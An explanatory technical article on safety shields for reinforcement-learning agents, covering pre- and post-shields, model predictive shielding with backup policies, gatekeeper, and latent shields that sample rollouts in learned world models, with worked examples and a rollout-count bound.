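# Safety shields that test actions in simulation, and how model error makes unsafe actions look safe

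## What a safety shield is and what it asks of a simulation

A safety shield checks each action a decision-making system chooses before the action takes effect, lets through those it classifies as safe and replaces the others. Most research on shields belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Control engineers work on much the same component for robots and vehicles, which they call a safety filter. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter as one that keeps the system it controls safe for all time from any starting point in a stated set.

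*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that delivers a parcel in a town laid out as a grid. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the cell the drone occupies. An *action* is a move north, east, south or west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain. Beside one building, the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability *p* and diagonally into the building with probability 1 − *p*. The *failure set* is the set of states that must never occur, here the cells with buildings. The *task policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which the drone chooses moves to deliver the parcel. States, actions and probabilities together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, in which P(s′ | s, a) is the probability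 that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Training alone does not keep the drone out of the buildings. An engineer can penalize each crash, but the drone has to crash to learn from the penalty, and good performance at the end of training does not prove that it is safe. In one grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava to reach a goal. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

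*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings. Its worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must stay in place for three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would raise 93 litres to 99, but 94 litres to 100, which the specification rules out. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank can overflow seconds later, before the valve can be closed again.

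This delay is why a shield has to look ahead. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats it as fundamental to safety-critical control, because an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state from which no later action averts disaster. Well before a car speeding towards a cliff reaches the edge, it is too late to stop or turn away. The 2025 review calls a state *dangerous* if the environment can force a failure from it whatever the agent does. A shield has to keep the system out of dangerous states as well as the failure set.

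### Before the choice or after it

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that either form can be converted into the other. The actions that a post-shield would leave unchanged form the list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once it has a rule for replacing actions that are not on its list.

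A pre-shield is easy to attach to several common learning algorithms because they accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and receives no information about the shield. But it can interfere with learning, because the agent may attribute the replacement action's reward to the action that was rejected. The replacement can be a random safe action, a fixed emergency manoeuvre or the safe action closest to the rejected one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared such schemes on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. Plain replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms, ahead of both the closest safe action and the pre-shield. If every check requires a simulation, a pre-shield must simulate each available action, while a post-shield can often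 check just one.

Researchers disagree about whether the shield can be removed after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad action has little reason to avoid it. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, report better results when they withdrew the shield gradually, though they also warn that an agent relies on a shield that is removed all at once. Where failures are serious, it is prudent to keep the shield on after training.

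### Computed in advance or simulated on the spot

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before the agent starts acting. They treat the problem as a game between the agent and an environment that may do anything the model permits. The algorithm starts from the failure states and works backwards. It marks every state from which the environment can force a failure in one step, then every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states are safe, and the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to one of them. For the water tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. At run time, the shield only looks up which actions are allowed.

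The backward pass takes time proportional to the size of the game. That size grows fast because each new quantity in the description of a state multiplies the number of states. One robot on a grid of 135 cells has 135 possible positions, but adding four other moving robots gives about 45 billion combinations. According to the 2025 review, the best current methods can handle up to billions of states. An Atari game console is far beyond that limit. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) explains that the state of a game is the content of a 128-byte memory plus a few registers and timers. The memory alone has 2^1024 possible settings, a number with 309 digits, though games never reach most of them.

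One remedy is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the submarine game Seaquest used only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. But somebody has to know in advance which features matter, and that is hard when a machine meets new surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car. There are good models of how a car moves, but the walls and trees are different on every street, and the state of a shield computed in advance for all streets would have to represent every possible arrangement of them.

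The alternative is to wait until an action needs checking, then analyse only what can follow from the present state. The shield simulates the system from that state for a limited number of steps, called the *horizon*. One simulated sequence of states and actions is a *rollout*. The vast majority of states never come up, so the shield needs no computation for them.

Simulating on the spot can take a lot of computation. The Atari shield uses the game emulator as its simulator, and *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case the shield must enumerate every path up to the horizon to find a safe one. With the drone's four moves and a horizon of ten, there are already about a million paths. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues save time by having their shield analyse the choices at the end of a corridor while the robot is still travelling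 down it. However, they can give no upper limit on the computing time, and they recommend the method only where the robot can wait. Bastani's shield avoids the enumeration by simulating a single *backup policy*, a rule designed only to keep the system safe.

### The four parts of a simulated check

To test an action in simulation, a shield needs an estimate of the current state, a model of an action's effects, a rule for choosing later actions in the simulation, and a test for failure. An error in any one of these can make the result wrong, even if the other three are perfect.

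To predict what an action will do, a simulation has to start from the system's current state. An emulator can read the state of a game from memory, but a drone has to infer its position from sensors. If that position is wrong, even a perfect simulation will make the wrong prediction. Carr and colleagues use a separate estimator to keep track of all the states the system could be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield then allows an action only if the system can stay safe whichever of those states it is actually in. The shield is still needed because the estimator doesn't predict what will happen next. But the shield can't correct a wrong estimate, so if a vision system mistakes a wall for open sky, the wall will be missing from the simulation.

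Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model, and the first open problem they list is how to obtain a reliable model. (They call any model of the environment a "world model", though the term more often means one that a program has learned from data.) Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states keeps its guarantee if its model contains transitions that never happen, which only make the shield more cautious. If the model lacks a transition that does happen, the proof no longer holds. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield permits everything from then on. This is mathematically sound, because a shield's guarantees cover only environments that fit its model, but it means that protection ends when the model turns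 out to be wrong.

Whether an action is safe depends on what the agent does next, so the simulation needs an assumption about later actions. A common assumption is that the agent will act as safely as it can from then on. The 2025 review gives an example in which this fails. In each of four steps, the agent can take action A, which carries no risk, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. At each step, taking B now and A from then on would stay within the limit, so the shield allows B. But an agent that takes B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. Assuming instead that the agent will act as dangerously as possible prevents this, but also blocks many harmless actions.

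Heck and colleagues prove that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can both keep the risk within the limit and avoid unnecessary interference. Suppose a system is equally likely to arrive at either of two places, each place offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk of failure may be at most one half. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the first place stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in the second, so a shield that never interferes unnecessarily must allow both policies. But the shield observes only the place where the system has arrived, so it would also allow a policy that takes the fatal action in both places and is certain to fail.

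**The test for failure.** Someone must specify which states count as failures, because the shield guards only against those. The Seaquest shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but had no rule about the objects that the submarine must avoid or destroy. The test also needs a horizon, which is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that looks two steps ahead and avoids a nearby vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that will carry it into another. An infinite horizon doesn't solve this problem when outcomes are random, because a small risk at every step makes failure nearly certain over enough steps. Finally, the test needs a limit on acceptable risk. In one experiment in the review, each cell had a wind that displaced the drone with probability 0.05, and the shield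 looked 20 steps ahead. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building, which reduced its reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, staying a little further from the walls and earning more reward than an unshielded drone.

### Two ways to be wrong

A shield passes an action or rejects it, and the action would in reality have led to failure or it would not.

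| | The action leads to failure | The action would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The shield passes it** | False clearance | Correct pass |
| **The shield rejects it** | Correct rejection | False alarm |

In the table, an action counts as leading to failure if the shield does not avert the failure by intervening later. When chance affects the outcome, a single crash does not prove that the shield was wrong to pass the action. With a risk limit of 3 per cent, a pass that preceded a drone crash was still correct if the true risk was 2 per cent, but it was a false clearance if the true risk was 20 per cent.

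A false alarm wastes time or reward, and too many can keep the agent from doing its job or discovering a good way to do it. A false clearance allows the accident that the shield exists to prevent. Designers therefore accept false alarms to avoid false clearances. In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, a verified check may reject a safe action but never passes an unsafe one. Checks that rely on a backup policy also err towards false alarms. Kim and colleagues observe that these checks judge an action by whether the emergency manoeuvre would succeed after it, so they sometimes interrupt a task policy that would have stayed safe.

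Krasowski and colleagues require the model to allow for at least everything that can really happen, so it must cover two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance in the world, such as a gust that comes in one flight out of twenty, and no amount of data removes it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when nobody has measured whether the gust comes in one flight out of twenty or one out of five, and data from more flights would reduce it. A shield can allow for the gusts by simulating them at the right frequency. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to allow for, because a simulation that uses the wrong frequency gives just as definite a risk figure as one that uses the right frequency.

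## Simulating a backup policy from the next state, with a known model

If the simulation is exact, a shield can prove an action safe for all time by simulating only a few seconds and checking that the system can still reach a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters for complex control systems, calls this region a *backup set*. For a car, it can be the set of states in which the car is stopped in a safe place. A spacecraft cannot stop, so its backup set may consist of safe orbits.

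Bastani built *model predictive shielding* on this idea. The method needs a function f that gives the next state for any state and action, a safe set (every state outside the failure set), a backup policy and an *invariant set*. The invariant set is a region of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the task policy's action for the current state x and uses f to compute the next state x′.
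2. It simulates the backup policy from x′, testing each simulated state in turn. If the state is in the invariant set, the check succeeds. If the state is outside the safe set, the check fails.
3. If N states go by without either result, the check fails.
4. After a success, the shield executes the task policy's action. After a failure, it executes the backup policy's action for x.

Each check takes time proportional to N. If that is too slow, the designer can set a time limit and count a timeout as a failed check.

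Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 41 m away, and the shield checks its actions every half second. The backup policy brakes at 7 m/s² and then keeps the car still, so the invariant set contains every state in which the car is at rest in front of the wall. The task policy proposes to hold the speed for the next half second, which would bring the car 10 m closer. Braking from there would take another 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 28.6 m. The total is 38.6 m, which is less than 41 m, so the shield passes the action. Half a second later, the wall is 31 m away and the task policy again proposes to hold the speed. Holding the speed and then braking would again take 38.6 m, which is now more than the distance to the wall, so the shield rejects the action and uses the backup policy, which stops the car 2.4 m from the wall.

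The horizon has to be long enough for the car to stop. Braking from 20 m/s takes about 2.9 seconds, so the simulated car comes to rest during the sixth half-second step. The shield therefore has to test the state in which braking starts and the six that follow, seven in total. With N = 5, it would reject the action even though the car could stop in time. In this method, a horizon that is too short can make the shield reject safe actions, but it can't make the shield accept unsafe ones.

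### Why one check at a time is enough

A state x is *recoverable* if the backup policy, starting from x₀ = x, reaches a state x_t in the invariant set for some t ≤ N − 1, and all the states x₀ to x_t are safe. The shield allows an action if and only if the next state is recoverable.

Bastani proves by induction that the system then stays safe forever. The proof shows that if the current state is recoverable, so is the next one. There are two cases:

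- The shield passes the task policy's action. It does this only if the next state is recoverable.
- The shield rejects the action and the backup policy acts. Since the current state is recoverable, the backup policy has a safe path from it into the invariant set. After one step along this path, the rest of the path is still safe and one step shorter. If the system is already in the invariant set, it stays there.

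Every recoverable state is safe, so a system that starts in one never fails. The shield also never has to find an escape manoeuvre in an emergency, because it checked one a step earlier. In the car example, the car braked at 31 m using the manoeuvre that the shield had simulated at 41 m.

The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which can be an unverified neural network, but it assumes that f is known and deterministic. Both cases of the induction require the real next state to match the one f predicts, so an error in f can break the guarantee even when the shield rejects an action. Perception must also be accurate. Bastani assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set, although the induction works from any recoverable state. When a program has to learn the dynamics from data, the guarantee holds only with high probability, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based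 Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

### Building a backup policy

Bastani's construction starts from *safe equilibrium points*, which are safe states in which the system can remain at rest if it keeps applying the right action. Examples are a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. An *equilibrium policy* keeps the system at such a point.

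If the backup policy were just an equilibrium policy, the shield would allow only actions that lead directly to an equilibrium, and the robot would never get anywhere. The backup policy therefore also includes a *recovery policy*, which brings the system to an equilibrium from wherever the task policy has taken it. For a car, this can mean braking hard. For a running robot, there is no obvious rule, so Bastani proposes training the policy by reinforcement learning. Training runs the task policy for a random number of steps, discards the resulting state if it is unsafe, and otherwise rewards the recovery policy for reaching the invariant set from there. The recovery policy does not need its own proof. If it is poor, fewer simulated recoveries succeed and the shield intervenes more often.

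The system rarely has to complete the recovery. Once a running robot has slowed enough for the task policy's next action to pass the check, the task policy takes over again and the robot keeps running.

Some equilibria are unstable. A pole balanced upright on a cart falls after the slightest push, so the equilibrium policy has to constantly correct small deviations. Bastani uses a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard controller that computes its action as a fixed linear function of the state, u = Kx, with x measured from the equilibrium. The matrix K minimizes a quadratic cost for deviations and effort under a linear approximation of the dynamics. The approximation is accurate near the equilibrium, but the proof requires a bound on how far away the system can be.

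The regulator's cost function, V(x) = xᵀPx, provides a way to find the invariant set. It is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. Suppose that at every state with V(x) ≤ ε, the controller's next step does not increase V. Then a system that starts in this region stays in it, so the region is invariant. If all its states are also safe, it can serve as the invariant set. The task is to find the largest ε for which both conditions hold. This means checking that certain polynomials are never negative, which is hard in general. Bastani instead requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares, a stricter condition that an efficient optimization method can check. The resulting region may be smaller than necessary, but it is invariant.

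Bastani tested the method on the cart with the pole. The cart had to move right at a target speed of 0.1 while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. The task policy and the recovery policy were small neural networks with 200 hidden units each, both trained on runs of 200 steps, and N was 100. Bastani compared three controllers over 100 random runs: the task policy alone, the full shield, and a shield with the equilibrium policy but no recovery policy. On runs of 200 steps, all three always kept the pole within the limit. The cart travelled furthest under the task policy alone and least under the shield without a recovery policy, which could not let it leave the invariant set.

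The difference in safety appeared when Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining. The proportion of safe states fell to almost zero for the task policy alone but remained at 100 per cent for both shields. Training had not prepared the task policy for longer runs, whereas the shield checked each action from the current state. The proof does not strictly cover this experiment, because the sum-of-squares method requires polynomial dynamics and those of a cart with a pole are not polynomial. Bastani therefore verified the controller on a degree-five polynomial approximation. He argues that such approximations are accurate enough for safety to hold in practice.

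### Looking ahead without a safe end state

A designer who cannot construct an invariant set can still simulate a few steps and look for failures. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* does this with the game emulator. The shield forbids an action if every continuation leads to failure within H steps, then chooses the agent's preferred action from those that remain. If every action is forbidden, the shield lets the agent take its original choice.

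The emulator offers 18 actions at every step, so a horizon of five allows about 1.9 million paths. The shield rarely has to simulate them all. It first simulates the agent's own choices, which are usually safe, and goes back to try alternatives only if those choices lead to a failure.

The experiments used two trained agents, 43 safety properties and 30 starting positions per game, with H = 5. With the shield, both agents completely satisfied the *shallow* properties without further training. A property is shallow if the agent can always avoid violating it by acting differently at some point in the ten frames before the violation. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, but the player can prevent this by stopping one frame before it would happen.

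Many other properties did not benefit at all. With or without the shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 did for the other. Some of these properties demand nearly perfect play, so a longer horizon might not have helped with all of them. But in Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, so a shield that looks five steps ahead detects the miss too late to prevent it. Model error can't explain these failures, because the shield simulates actions in the same emulator that runs the game.

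An exact simulation can pass an action that makes a crash inevitable. Suppose the wall is 37 m away and the shield searches five half-second steps ahead for any path without a collision. If the car holds its speed for one step and brakes for four, it covers 10 + 26 = 36 m without hitting the wall, so the shield lets the car hold its speed. But after those five steps the car is still moving at 6 m/s and needs another 2.6 m to stop, and the wall is 1 m away. If the car had braked at once, it would have stopped with more than 8 m to spare.

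At the next check, the wall is 27 m away. Even with full braking, the car would cover 28 m in the next five steps, so the shield finds no safe path and lets the task policy choose the action. The shield has detected the danger half a second too late. Model predictive shielding would have rejected the first action, because the simulated car never stops before the wall.

A short simulation can miss danger that comes later, as when a robot steps onto a conveyor belt that leads to an acid vat. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains that a planned trajectory ending outside a suitable set of states risks a violation later, so a system should not simply execute it. A longer horizon helps, but an exhaustive search over hundreds of frames is infeasible. Requiring a safe end state solves the problem with far less computation, provided that someone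 can specify such a state and a policy that reaches it. This is easy for a car, but for most Atari games it would take a good understanding of rules that are hidden inside the emulator.

### Less cautious recovery

Model predictive shielding can raise false alarms because it tries the backup policy after only one step. Suppose a car approaches a railway crossing, and stopping on the rails counts as a failure. If the car drove on for one step and then braked, it would stop on the rails, so the shield makes it brake at once. But if it drove on for three seconds, it could cross the rails and stop safely on the other side.

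A related method called *gatekeeper* would find this second option. As Kim and colleagues describe it, gatekeeper simulates the task policy followed by the backup policy for many different switching times, and chooses the latest one that keeps the whole trajectory safe and ends in the invariant set. Between searches, it counts down to the chosen switching time, so the system follows the trajectory that passed the check. Model predictive shielding is the special case in which the only switching time considered is one step. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. Gatekeeper has to run more simulations, but it can run them in parallel.

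Even when an intervention is necessary, the backup policy may hinder the task. Halting a robot in front of an obstacle keeps it safe, but the task policy may then propose the same direct route, and the shield may reject it again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports that this problem got worse with training in many of its tests. The agent explored less, kept to the direct path and needed the shield more often.

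Their method uses the same check as Bastani's. When an action fails, however, a planner searches for a better replacement. It looks for a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximizes

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

on the condition that the states it passes through are recoverable. R is the reward for a step, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q is the agent's learned estimate of all the reward still to come after the last planned step. It lets the planner take account of what lies beyond its horizon, such as a puddle on one side of the goal that makes the route on the other side preferable.

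The shield executes only the first action of the plan and then starts again. If the planner finds no plan, the old backup policy takes over. Either way the next state is recoverable, so the safety proof still holds. A bad estimate Q can make the recovery slow or clumsy, but not unsafe.

Banerjee and colleagues call the reward lost through such interventions the *recovery regret*. It is the expected difference between the best return the agent could obtain from a state and the return from taking the replacement action and then acting optimally, counting only states in which the shield intervenes. They prove that with an ideal planner, a bound on this regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps in the plan. With γ = 0.99, the value Bastani used for the cart, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the bound gives little indication of how well a five-step plan will do.

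The experiments covered 13 tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles, such as a goal behind two rotating walls with a gap in each. During training, the agent treated each rejected action as a bad experience and also learned from the action the planner chose instead. Averaging the published table's figures for those eight tasks gives about 21 interventions per episode, against 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. (The text of the paper gives 24.7 and 124.1, but the 76 per cent reduction in its summary fits the table.) In the hardest task, with thick rotating walls and an agent that can accelerate in any direction, interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode, and the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The benefit was smaller elsewhere, and in one task without moving obstacles, a car climbing a hill, the ordinary shield earned a slightly higher return.

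Three methods that only penalize or limit unsafe behaviour during training failed to achieve a positive return in any of the eight moving-obstacle tasks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, these agents learned to avoid both the obstacles and the goal.

In the same hard task, planning one step ahead was not enough. Five-step and nine-step plans eventually led to the same performance, but the nine-step plans reached it sooner. At five steps, planning took an average of 0.4 seconds whenever the shield intervened, in unoptimized code on a single processor thread. That is nearly as long as the interval between checks in the car example. Like Bastani's method, this one assumes a perfect deterministic model. In these tasks, the walls rotated predictably and the agent observed their exact angles.

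### Replanning when the surroundings change

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to grid worlds. Dyna-Q learns a table of values Q(s, a), one for each state and action, from both real and simulated experience. If the world changes after training and an obstacle blocks the usual route, that route still has the highest values in the table, and an ordinary shield makes the agent stop in front of the obstacle permanently.

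The predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy will remain safe for the next N steps. If not, the shield copies the part of the table that covers the nearby states and simulates further learning on the copy. Whenever the simulated agent tries an unsafe action, the shield replaces it, as it would in reality. The values in the copy therefore take the shield's future interventions into account, and a route that ends in front of an obstacle gets a lower value. The agent then chooses its next action from the copy. Occasionally it chooses at random, which helps it escape loops.

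The safety guarantee comes from a separate safety controller, not from this simulation. Jin and colleagues assume that this controller already exists and identifies the safe actions in every state it covers. The shield checks the final action against it. The simulated learning only determines which safe action the agent takes, so errors in the simulated rewards may cause a detour but not a collision. An error in the safety controller's own model could still cause a collision.

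In the first test, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. With an ordinary shield it stopped, and with the predictive shield at N = 0 it got caught in a loop. At N = 1, it found a new route. Averaged over several starting positions, its paths were 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and each step took 1.15 seconds to compute. At N = 2, paths were 5 per cent longer and each step took 1.76 seconds. An agent retrained in the changed world found the shortest paths, but retraining takes many more runs.

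In the second test, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The retrained agent took a detour, and its paths were 35 per cent longer than the best possible. With the predictive shield at N = 1, the agent started on the detour but turned back when the gate opened, so its paths were only 6 per cent longer than the best possible. The ordinary shield did best because the agent waited at the gate, which soon opened. If the gate had opened much later, waiting would have been worse than taking the detour.

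These results come from grids of at most 49 cells, with obstacles that stand still or a gate that opens once. Freely moving obstacles are much more difficult to handle, because a hard guarantee has to cover everywhere they might go. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of their grid.

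## Sampling futures from a learned world model

The methods described so far simulate actions with equations of motion, a game emulator or a map. A robot that moves through an unfamiliar building with only a camera has none of these. But it can record what it observes, what it does and what it observes next, and a program can learn a model from that record. The shield then runs its simulations in the learned model.

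With a learned world model, designers have to specify what counts as a failure but not how the environment behaves. The methods below assume that each step produces a label marking the new state as safe or unsafe. The program learns from these labels what failure looks like, so some failures have to happen before the shield can predict others. He, León and Belardinelli (2021) introduced this approach as *latent shielding* in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*. They accept safety violations during training as necessary unless the model can be trained in advance.

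### The parts of the model

He and colleagues built their shield on Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning programs that learn a world model and train their policies inside it. Their world model compresses each situation into a *latent state* of 230 numbers and predicts how those numbers change. Predicting camera images directly would be wasteful, because each image in their grid world contains 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), and few of them matter for what happens next.

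The latent state at time t has two parts. The recurrent state h carries information forward from earlier steps, such as the direction in which an object is moving, which a single image doesn't show. The stochastic part z describes whatever h leaves uncertain about the present moment. Four kinds of component work with them:

- The recurrent model computes the next recurrent state from the previous latent state and the action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). Chance plays no part in this step.
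- The encoder combines hₜ with the current observation oₜ and gives a probability distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), from which the program draws zₜ.
- The transition predictor gives a distribution for the same quantity without the observation, p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- The prediction heads compute other quantities from the latent state, including the reward and whether the episode has ended. One of them, the decoder, reconstructs the image.

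All of these except the two-part state are neural networks, trained together on recorded sequences. One part of the training objective penalizes errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward. Another penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the transition predictor's, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The transition predictor thus learns to produce from hₜ alone the distribution that the encoder would produce with the image.

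After that, the model can run without images. To produce a rollout, the shield encodes the current observation once and applies the proposed action. The recurrent model computes h₁, the transition predictor gives a distribution, and the program draws ẑ₁ from it. The policy chooses the next action based on this new latent state, and the cycle repeats. Because each ẑ is a random draw, repeating the procedure from the same start gives a different future. The decoder isn't needed, though engineers can use it to view what the shield predicted in a rejected rollout as pictures.

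A shield needs the world model to have one more head, which predicts failure. A classifier added by He and colleagues labels each latent state safe or unsafe. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replaced the classifier with a head that predicts a cost, with a target of 0 for a safe state and a fixed number C for a violation. The predicted cost can fall between these values, so if the timing of a collision is uncertain, the model can spread the cost over several consecutive steps.

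### The first latent shields

Latent shielding approximates the bounded-prescience shield, which exhaustively searches an Atari emulator for a safe path. Latent shielding instead samples a fixed number of rollouts in which the task policy chooses the actions, sometimes with a little added noise. This concentrates computation on futures the agent is likely to reach. If the proportion of rollouts with an unsafe state exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds a safe rollout, and acts at random if it finds none.

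If an untrained shield's classifier starts out labelling every state unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, and the model never gets the data that would correct the classifier. He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield gradually. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second, and permanently on after episode 30. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start.

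The grid-world experiment also gives an idea of how much safety is lost by using a learned model, because one comparison agent had a bounded-prescience shield with access to the real simulator. The agents had to reach targets and avoid red cells, and each result is an average over five training runs. On a fixed grid, the agent with the real simulator committed no violations. The agent with the latent shield committed 1,262 during training and 0.30 per episode in later tests, compared with 2,306 and 2.25 for an unshielded agent. The latent-shield agent also earned the most reward of the three.

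When every episode had a new grid, the latent shield reduced test violations from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode. During training, when the model was still poor, violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

In a second task, a car had to approach the edge of a cliff quickly without going over, and at each step its controls could stick, repeating the previous action. With a sticking probability of 0.5, the latent shield reduced falls from 0.54 to 0.18 per episode. The bounded-prescience shield averaged 0.22, but the standard deviations were 0.84 or more, so the experiment doesn't show which shield is better. With a sticking probability of 0.1, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent fell in the tests, and the shielded one earned less reward.

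The shields looked only two steps ahead in the grid world and six in the cliff task. Goodall and Belardinelli extended the idea to Atari games, using a later version of Dreamer and rollouts of 15 steps. They extended the lookahead to 30 steps, about two seconds of play, with safety critics that estimate the cost beyond the end of a rollout. Their shield hands control to a backup policy, trained inside the world model to minimize predicted cost, instead of trying other actions one by one. They no longer needed a schedule for introducing the shield.

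They tested this version on two games, with one training run per agent. In Assault, violations fell from 11,726 to 8,579 and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040.

### The check, step by step

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* turned this design into a general method with a mathematical analysis. A designer chooses a horizon n and an acceptable risk Δ. The requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the system stays safe for the next n steps under the task policy. At each step, the shield does the following:

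1. It encodes the current observation as a latent state and starts m rollouts from there. Each begins with the proposed action, and the task policy chooses the rest.
2. It adds up the predicted costs along each rollout, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A violation within n steps adds at least γⁿ⁻¹C, so the shield counts a rollout as safe if the total is lower than that.
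3. It divides the number of safe rollouts by m, which gives an estimate μ̂ of the probability of staying safe.
4. If μ̂ is at least 1 − Δ + ε, it executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The margin ε allows for sampling error. In the experiments, Δ was 0.1, ε was 0.09 and m was 512, so μ̂ had to be at least 0.99. The shield passed an action if at most five of the 512 rollouts failed.

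The margin causes false alarms. An action with a true risk of 5 per cent meets the requirement, but about 26 of its 512 rollouts will fail, so the shield will reject it. Lowering the threshold to 1 − Δ − ε would avoid these false alarms but cause false clearances. Goodall and Belardinelli chose the stricter threshold.

This check simulates the task policy, whereas Bastani's model predictive shield simulates the backup policy. A successful check in Bastani's shield therefore also establishes that the backup policy can keep the system safe. The rollouts in this check show whether the task policy is heading toward an unsafe state, but not whether the backup policy could recover. When this shield rejects an action, safety depends on how well the backup policy has learned to recover, and early in training it has learned very little.

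### How many rollouts are enough

Let μ be the true probability that a rollout in the model stays safe. Each rollout is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "safe" with probability μ, and μ̂ is the proportion of safe results in m independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this proportion is far from μ:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Suppose the designer wants this probability to be at most δ. It is enough to require 2 exp(−2mε²) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2 and taking natural logarithms gives −2mε² ≤ log(δ/2), and solving for m gives

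m ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence corresponds to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Since log 40 ≈ 3.689 and 3.689/0.02 ≈ 184.4, the shield needs 185 rollouts. This number doesn't depend on how complicated the world is or how far ahead the shield looks, although longer rollouts take more time to compute.

Precision is expensive. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number from 185 to 18,445. Confidence is much cheaper, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only raises it to 381. For the settings in the Atari experiments, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.0005. (Goodall and Belardinelli give a value of about 0.1, which doesn't follow from this formula.)

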